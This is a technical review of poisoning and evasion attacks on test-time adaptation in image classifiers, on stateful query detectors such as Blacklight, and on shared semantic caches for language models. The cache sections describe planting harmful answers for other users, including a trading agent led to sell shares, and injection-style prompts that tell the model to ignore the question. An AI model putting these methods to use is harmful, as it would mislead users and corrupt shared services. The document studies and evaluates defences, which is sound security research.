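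On CIFAR-100-C, the high-entropy attack raises SAR's error more than the low-entropy attack does (to 56.09%, compared with 43.25%), even though SAR's filter should remove uncertain inputs. Without the feature constraint, the high-entropy attack left SAR's error at 31.68%, almost the same as with no attack, so the filter probably rejected nearly all the poisoned inputs. The constraint may stop the attack from making the model fully uncertain, which would put more poisoned inputs below the filter's entropy threshold while their gradients are still large. EATA's redundancy test also skips many moderately uncertain inputs, which could be why its error rose only to 37.86%.

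A poisoned model can still make fewer errors than one that never adapts. On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0% and SAR's from 61.3% to 72.6%, but both stayed below the static model's 82.1%.

### Ordinary adversarial examples make weak poison

An input that fools the model doesn't necessarily corrupt it. Su and colleagues also sent ordinary adversarial examples, which maximise the classifier's loss on the attacker's own images. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error on benign images fell slightly, from 19.72% to 18.55%, and EATA's barely changed, from 18.03% to 18.17%. Images from AutoAttack raised Tent's error to 26.29% but EATA's only to 19.12%. So when an update filter accepts a confidently misclassified image, the harm to later users may be small unless the image was designed to poison the model.

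DIA and TePA were also weaker under the stricter rules. DIA raised EATA's error to 18.94% and TePA raised it to 23.37%. Su and colleagues conclude that adapting models are more robust than the earlier work suggested. The comparison is a little unfair to DIA, which was designed to exploit the normalisation of a shared batch, because the poisoned and honest images are now in separate batches.

A filter can even increase the influence of poisoned inputs that the model is confident about. Suppose half of all inputs are poisoned, and the filter accepts all of these but only half of the benign ones. Two-thirds of the images the model learns from are then poisoned. If a stricter threshold still accepts every poisoned input but only a fifth of the benign ones, the poisoned share rises to 83%. If an attacker poisons only 5% of inputs, they make up 9.5% of the images the model learns from with the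 first threshold and about 21% with the second.

### Which defences reduced the damage

Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added defences one at a time. The table shows the error rate, in per cent, on benign CIFAR-10-C images.

| Defences | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| Entropy threshold | 35.86 | 46.24 |
| Threshold and augmentation | 20.05 | 24.01 |
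| Threshold, augmentation and parameter averaging | 19.76 | 20.22 |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.30 | 20.41 |
| Random restoration without the others | 50.68 | 29.68 |

The entropy threshold here was 5% of the maximum, compared with 40% in EATA and SAR. With ten classes, an image passes only if the model gives its top class a probability of at least about 98%. The stricter threshold halved the error under the high-entropy attack, but under the low-entropy attack the model still did worse than one that never adapted (43.81%). A stricter threshold evidently does not protect against poisoned images that have lower entropy than the benign ones.

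Adding augmentation then nearly halved the error under both attacks. Augmentation trains the model to give the same prediction for an image and altered copies of it, and a carefully computed perturbation often loses its effect when the image changes. Parameter averaging keeps a second, slowly changing model, which supplies the predictions and guides the updates. Each update moves this model 0.1% of the way towards the current parameters, so it takes about 700 updates to absorb half of a lasting change. Random restoration resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1%. It helped on its own but added nothing to the other three.

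CoTTA combines augmentation, averaging and restoration, while ROID weights inputs by certainty and diversity and continually blends the model with the original. These measures only partly protect the model. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary adversarial examples raised CoTTA's error from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%. When the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period, CoTTA's error rose to 72.4%, from 62.5% without an attack.

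These defences also use up the computation that filters are meant to save. In Cha and colleagues' timings, CoTTA was much slower than Tent. Su and colleagues didn't redesign their attacks to survive augmentation, so the lowest errors in the table are probably too optimistic.

### Skipped inputs still affect the normalisation

A filter can't undo the first kind of influence between users. It needs a prediction to compute the entropy, and by the time the network has produced one, the image has already changed the batch's means and spreads. If EATA skips the image, it leaves the image out of the gradient, but the predictions it returns still depend on that image.

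*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that mixes 40 poisoned images with 160 clean ones in the same batch, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Like DIA, the attack uses the other images in the batch, but it doesn't need the correct labels.

The attack uses features from the network's last layer in place of labels. It moves the benign images' features away from the average of their predicted class and towards the average of the whole batch. It also moves them as far as possible from where they were before adaptation. Classes that were separate start to overlap, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

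The next table gives the percentage error on the benign CIFAR-10-C images. The first method only recomputes the normalisation statistics, without any learning. SoTTA combines an input filter with a sharpness step, much like SAR.

| Method | No attack | Attacker knows current parameters | Attacker knows initial parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 19.98 | 38.87 | 36.03 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 37.95 | 35.98 |
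| EATA | 23.05 | 40.15 | 37.41 |
| SAR | 19.70 | 37.33 | 34.83 |
| SoTTA | 20.27 | 38.37 | 36.29 |

All five methods lose between 17 and 19 points when the attacker knows the current parameters. The statistics-only method can't learn from poisoned images, so its whole loss comes from normalisation. The other methods lose about as much, which suggests that most of their loss comes from normalisation too. A filter that rejected every poisoned image would therefore probably have done little better. Rifat and colleagues instead blame the filters' failure on the low entropy of most of their poisoned images, which would certainly help the images pass.

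The damage depends on how much of the batch the attacker controls. EATA's error rose by less than 4 points when 10 of 200 images were poisoned, and by 29 points when 80 were.

An operator could recompute the statistics from only the accepted images and predict again, but this takes a second forward pass, and poisoned images that the model classifies confidently would still be accepted. Models that normalise each image separately avoid the problem, as do methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset. Putting each user's images in a separate batch would also help, at least when users send enough images to fill one.

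### Medians instead of means

MedBN (median batch normalisation) replaces the mean of each channel with the median. An attacker can shift a mean by any amount with one extreme value, but a median stays within the range of the benign values as long as they are in the majority. In the example with ten activations, the median stays at 2 after the attacker adds the value 12.

MedBN still computes the spread as an average of squared distances, but measures them from the median. In the example, the standard deviation becomes 3.26, and an honest activation of 3 becomes 0.31, which is better than 0 but well below the original 1.22. Replacing this average with a median reduced the success rate of a targeted DIA attack on CIFAR-10-C from 19.2% to 2.9%, but raised the error without an attack on ImageNet-C from 69.6% to 85.1%, so MedBN keeps the average.

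They tested MedBN with Tent on batches of 200 that contained 40 malicious images. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the victim image got the wrong label the attacker chose.

| Attack | Ordinary batch normalisation | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model | 72.4 | 18.4 |
| Initial parameters only | 53.7 | 11.2 |
| Adaptive, with full knowledge | 31.9 | 7.5 |

The adaptive attack adds a penalty for any difference between the medians of the malicious and honest activations. It was much weaker than the attack without the penalty, even against ordinary batch normalisation. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the simpler attack, so a weaker adaptive attack is little evidence that MedBN is robust.

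The median also hinders gradient attacks, because its derivative is zero for every value except the one or two in the middle. The attacker can avoid this by crafting the images on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation and sending them to the model with MedBN. When Rifat and colleagues did this, MedBN largely failed to prevent the damage. As with the purifiers in the 2022 case study, part of MedBN's apparent strength seems to come from gradients that are hard to use.

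Wu and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy, mixing the batch's statistics with those from training. In Rifat and colleagues' tests, an 80% weight on the training statistics lowered the statistics-only method's error under attack from 38.9% to 34.2%. But increasing this weight also reduces the benefit of adapting.

### Targeted attacks that leave other users alone

Poisoned inputs that raise the error for everyone may be easy to notice, even without labels, if the model suddenly predicts one class far too often. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that changes only the predictions for images with a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on an object that the victim later photographs. The attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method or the victim's images, and the poisoned images must be in the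 same batch as the victim's.

To craft the poison, the attacker repeatedly splits their own images into three random groups. The first gets the trigger and represents the victims' inputs, the second gets the perturbations, and the third stays clean and represents other users' inputs. The attack uses one loss to push predictions on the triggered images towards the target label and another to penalise changes in predictions on the clean images. The gradients of these losses conflicted in 99.9% of the steps. Adding the losses together reduced the success rate to 37.7%, while a rule that stays close to the first gradient and uses the second only as a correction reached 91.0%.

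The next table gives the percentage of triggered images that got the target label when the trigger was a wave pattern over the whole image. The budget for the poisoned images was 16/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 89.6 | 66.9 | 96.8 |
| EATA | 90.2 | 76.4 | 95.2 |
| SAR | 95.9 | 81.5 | 97.0 |

Without the attack, at most about 3% of the triggered images got the target label. The filters gave almost no protection, and on both CIFAR datasets the attack worked better on EATA and SAR than on Tent. The poisoned images had lower entropy than the benign ones, so the filters were unlikely to skip them. The crafting procedure also computes its losses on the initial model without simulating a parameter update, so it optimises the poison's effect through normalisation. The filters would therefore have been of limited use even if they had skipped the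 poisoned images.

The overall mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only that mix would probably miss the attack. The attack still had a success rate of about 80% against MedBN, but only about 13% against CoTTA. When Nguyen and Nguyen applied blurs, crops and flips to the poisoned images, the rate against CoTTA rose to about 41%, even though they hadn't optimised the attack against that method.

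### Pooling predictions instead of skipping inputs

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes SAFER, a defence that rejects unreliable views of an image instead of whole images. SAFER makes several altered copies of each image and applies a blur or another smoothing filter to every copy, usually along with other changes. This weakens the attacker's perturbation in the copies but not in the original, so the model's prediction for the original should differ from its predictions for the copies.

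SAFER measures how strongly the features of each view $v$ correlate with those of the other views. It sets negative correlations to zero, drops the view $m$ with the lowest score $\rho_v$, and weights the others by their scores:

$$w_m = 0, \qquad w_v = \frac{\rho_v}{\sum_{u\neq m}\rho_u}\quad (v\neq m).$$

If the original scores 0.2 and three copies score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The adaptation method then learns from the weighted average of the copies' predictions. The update can still include a poisoned image, but ideally with the right label.

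As written, Koziak and Guo's formula averages each score over the whole batch, so SAFER drops the same view for every image. If an attacker poisons only a few images, the batch's originals may still agree well with their copies on average. SAFER would then keep the original view for the poisoned images too, although the copies would still reduce its influence.

The SAFER paper reports that SAFER makes several adaptation methods more robust on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, a similar dataset. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about SAFER and prepares ordinary adversarial examples in advance on another model. This is a weak test, because ordinary adversarial examples did little damage to EATA in Su and colleagues' experiments.

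SAFER also needs a forward pass for every view of an image, even a harmless one. A variant, SAFER-A, gives the original more weight when its features agree with those of the copies. This works like a soft gate, but it saves no computation because the system has already processed the copies by then. An attacker who knows the defence could optimise the poison to survive smoothing, and the original and its copies would then agree on the wrong class.

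## Can the check for near-duplicates be exploited?

A system that skips near-duplicates can compare predictions, internal features or raw inputs, and these comparisons often disagree. EATA compares predictions, so two different photographs can count as duplicates, while an image and its adversarial copy usually don't. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the original a probability of 0.9 for one class and the copy 0.9 for another, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes each time. The cosine similarity of the two predictions is then only 0.03. A comparison of raw pixels would treat the two images as near-duplicates, because the attacker has barely changed the original. Comparing internal features can match two versions of a picture even if many pixels differ, but an attacker with a similar network can use its gradients to alter those features.

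A wrong match does little direct harm in EATA, because a match only makes it skip an update. It matters more in a system that responds to a match by returning a stored answer.

### Pushing a class out of EATA's updates

An attacker can shift the running average in EATA's redundancy test. The figures below come from applying EATA's formula to an idealised stream of images, not from a measured attack. The stream has ten classes, the similarity threshold is 0.4, and the latest batch makes up a tenth of the average. Every prediction gives one class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the others. Honest users send all classes equally often.

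At first the average is spread evenly across the classes, and cats pass with a similarity of 0.35. The attacker then sends a batch of only cats. EATA accepts the whole batch because it compares each image with the average from before the batch. The batch raises the share of "cat" in the average from 10% to 18%, which raises the next cat's similarity to 0.58. EATA now skips all cats, including those from honest users. Images from the other classes have a similarity of 0.31 and still pass.

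How fast the average recovers depends on which images it covers, and Niu and colleagues describe this in two ways. In their text, the average covers only images that the model has learned from, but in their formula it covers the whole batch. The table gives the number of honest batches in which EATA would skip cats before accepting them again.

| Attacker's input | Only selected images count | All images count |
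|---|---|---|
| One batch of cats | 5 | 16 |
| Ten batches of cats in a row | 5 | 34 |
| The first batch after a start or reset | 21 | 38 |

If only selected images count towards the average, sending more cats right after the first batch has no effect, because EATA skips them all. The average doesn't change until images from other classes dilute it. The attacker can send another batch of cats as soon as EATA accepts them again, so about one batch in every six or seven is enough to exclude honest users' cats almost permanently. If all images count, the skipped cats keep raising the share of "cat" in the average, which reaches 62% after ten batches. The first batch shifts the average the most because EATA has no earlier average to mix it with.

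If all images count towards the average, the attacker doesn't need to fill whole batches. An attacker with slightly more than 2% of the traffic could send only cats and eventually push that class's share of the average past the limit of about 11.6%. With 5% of the traffic, this takes five batches. With a thousand classes and the ImageNet threshold of 0.05, a single confident image in a batch of 64 can exclude its class from the next batch, so ordinary traffic must often exclude classes too.

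The attacker gains little from this alone, although it could matter if the images have changed and the model hasn't yet adapted to the new cats. The exclusion is an obstacle to poisoning, though the balanced low-entropy attack of Su and colleagues avoids it. An operator could remove the redundancy test, but EATA would then need 40% more backward passes on the strongest Gaussian noise. Putting each user's images in a separate batch protects other users' normalisation, but it would make the attack easier by giving the attacker whole batches.

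### Treating near-duplicates as a sign of attack

An attacker who can only query a model usually has to send it many slightly different versions of the same image. Stateful detection records past inputs and looks for such a series. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting the process of building an adversarial example instead of the finished example. The system extracts features from each image with a neural network and bans an account if a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar images from that account.

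Blacklight, a later system, compares raw pixels across all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, hashes short runs of pixels and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If a new fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one, Blacklight rejects the image. It stopped all the standard attacks in its designers' tests.

An attacker can learn about the similarity rule from each rejection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) exploits this with an attack called OARS. OARS sends copies of an image with different amounts of random noise and uses binary search to find the smallest amount that mostly avoids rejection. It then runs an ordinary attack with queries at least that far apart, and replaces any query that Blacklight rejects with a newly drawn one.

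On CIFAR-10, six standard attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight, while their OARS versions succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. One OARS version needed about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. At typical prices, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. Against the 2019 system, which keeps a separate record for each account, standard attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts.

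When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected less similar images, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detection and false alarms, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of feature extractors.

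Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, trace part of the weakness to the gap between the similarity a designer has in mind and the quick approximation the system computes. If $D$ is the intended distance between two images and $\tilde D$ the approximation, the attacker looks for a pair with

$$D(x,x')\le\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \tilde D(x,x')\ge\delta,$$

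where $\epsilon$ is small and $\delta$ is large. Against Blacklight, they changed one random pixel in each short run by about one rounding step. The images still looked alike, but nearly all their hashes differed. The attack needs little probing of the defence, unlike OARS.

Blacklight also raises false alarms when harmless images resemble each other. Lee and colleagues tested it on a mix of 5,000 ordinary images, 2,000 stills from camera footage, and queries from an attack. With its default settings, Blacklight had a false-positive rate of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, and most of the false alarms came from the stills. The paper defines this rate inconsistently, but the rate is probably the share of harmless images that Blacklight flagged. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but reduced detection to 67% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

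Lee and colleagues' own system randomises the rounding with a secret value, then tests whether the predicted probabilities in a series of similar images depend on earlier ones. An attacker chooses each query partly based on previous answers, whereas the predictions for camera stills should vary more or less independently. The system's average detection rate was 100%, with false-positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. They also report that it withstands OARS, but that evaluation concerns the hashing stage. Because the attacker also controls the order of the queries, the test for dependence needs to be evaluated against an adaptive attack designed for it.

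### Inheriting an earlier result

Camera stills are also where reusing results would save the most computation. Suppose a gate stores its decision for each image and applies it to near-duplicates. With a slow gate like DGAP's, each reuse would save a 6-second probe. An attacker submits a clean photograph, which the gate decides needs no treatment, and then an adversarial copy. The copy's pixels are nearly the same, so the gate reuses that decision and the copy goes to the static model undefended.

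Comparing pixels more accurately wouldn't prevent this, since the two images really are similar. With rounding as coarse as Blacklight's, which uses steps of 50, a pixel at a random position within a step has an 84% chance of being able to move by 8 in a given direction without crossing into the next step. An attacker who knows where the steps begin could therefore keep the fingerprint unchanged and still use most of the usual perturbation budget.

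If the system stores the final label instead of the gate's decision, the adversarial copy gets the correct label and the attack fails. But the attacker can submit an adversarial image that defeats the defence first. The system then stores the wrong label and returns it when an honest user later sends the clean photograph. The attacker has to guess which photograph the user will send, which is easiest with widely shared pictures.

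None of the gated defences discussed earlier stores its decisions, so nobody has measured these attacks on them. The closest evidence comes from semantic caches for large language models. A semantic cache turns each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. If the embedding is close enough to that of a stored question, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. Some caches share answers between users, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that an attacker can use this sharing to plant answers for other users.

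In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated such an attack. The attacker picks a question that a victim is likely to ask and writes a different prompt that makes the language model produce a harmful answer. A gradient-guided search then finds text that, when appended to the prompt, moves its embedding close to that of the victim's question. The attacker submits the extended prompt, and the system stores the harmful answer. To check whether the attack worked, the attacker sends the victim's question and measures the response time, since a stored answer arrives faster.

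The table gives the percentage of the 50 ordinary questions tested that retrieved the planted answer. In the surrogate version, the attacker tests candidates on a local copy of a similar system and uses the real service only for a final check.

| System | Simple genetic search | Attack tested on the real service | Attack tested on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 36.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
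| AWS Bedrock | 12.4 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| Azure | 15.2 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

The attack doesn't need the exact embedding model. When Zhang and colleagues computed the added text on one model and tested it on another, the hit rate was between 50% and 87%, compared with 92% to 94% on the same model. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user's question about market news retrieved a planted answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares.

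Zhang and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is inherent, because a cache has to match similar questions while a secure hash has to separate them. Their formal result is weaker. For example, if a stored answer is correct for 2% of questions but returned for 5%, it must be wrong for at least 60% of the questions that receive it. This follows from counting alone and doesn't show that every useful cache has collisions an attacker can find. The measured hit rates are much stronger evidence.

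### What safer reuse costs

Giving each user a separate cache prevents attackers from planting results for others, but it also prevents users from sharing legitimate results. If 1,000 users each ask the same question once, the system computes the answer 1,000 times instead of once. Separate caches also don't stop the system from reusing a gate's decision about a clean photograph for an adversarial copy, because the attacker can submit both from one account.

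Adding a secret string to every question before computing the embedding keeps the shared savings, but Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so well over half of the attacks would still have worked. Requiring a closer match makes the attacker's search harder but also rejects honest rephrasings. The strictest version is exact matching with a secure hash, which stops both adversarial copies and different questions from matching a stored input. However, it saves no computation on camera stills, because they are almost never identical.

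If the system recomputes a random 5% of the answers it would otherwise reuse, it keeps about 95% of the computation that reuse saves. It would return a planted answer 19 times on average before a check caught it. This could be good enough against an attacker who wants to mislead thousands of people, but it hardly protects a single targeted victim.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every match. When a question matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a new answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its beginning is similar in meaning to those tokens. The attacker can freely choose the wording of the planted question but has less control over how the answer begins.

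The next table gives the percentage of planted answers that the cache returned, counting only cases where the attacker had got the language model to produce the intended answer. The first attack is Zhang and colleagues' method, and the others wrap the victim's question in extra instructions. The perplexity filter rejects questions with unnatural wording.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | LaCache |
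|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question with added text | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| Request to print the harmful answer | 91 | 87 | 4 |
| Order to ignore the question | 95 | 93 | 1 |
| False background information | 97 | 97 | 14 |

LaCache still reused answers for 93% of honest rephrasings, compared with 100% without the check. Liang and colleagues estimate that it keeps 73% to 97% of the cache's computational savings, depending on how often questions match and how long the answers are. They also tried checking only borderline matches, but to get similar protection they had to check nearly all the attacks.

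LaCache comes with a proof that it detects attacks with high probability, but the proof assumes that the harmful answer differs in meaning from the real one and that the difference shows in the first tokens. An adaptive attack designed to make the first tokens of the two answers similar succeeded in at most 2% of cases. A simpler attack, a request that the language model give the correct answer first and add the harmful content afterwards, succeeded in 17% of all attempts. In most of these successes, the harmful part followed a genuine answer and often contradicted it, so a careful reader might notice the attack, but a program that acts on the whole answer might not.

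A gate for images could apply a similar check with almost no extra computation, because the static model's prediction is already available. The system would store the predicted class with each decision and reuse the decision only if the new image gets the same class. An adversarial copy that changes the predicted class would then go through the gate as usual. To get past this check, the attacker would need a stored image that passed the gate with the wrong class and still counts as a near-duplicate of the adversarial one. Such a pair is hard to find if the system compares pixels. If it compares features, the attacker might be able to create one by optimisation, as the attacks on semantic caches do with embeddings.
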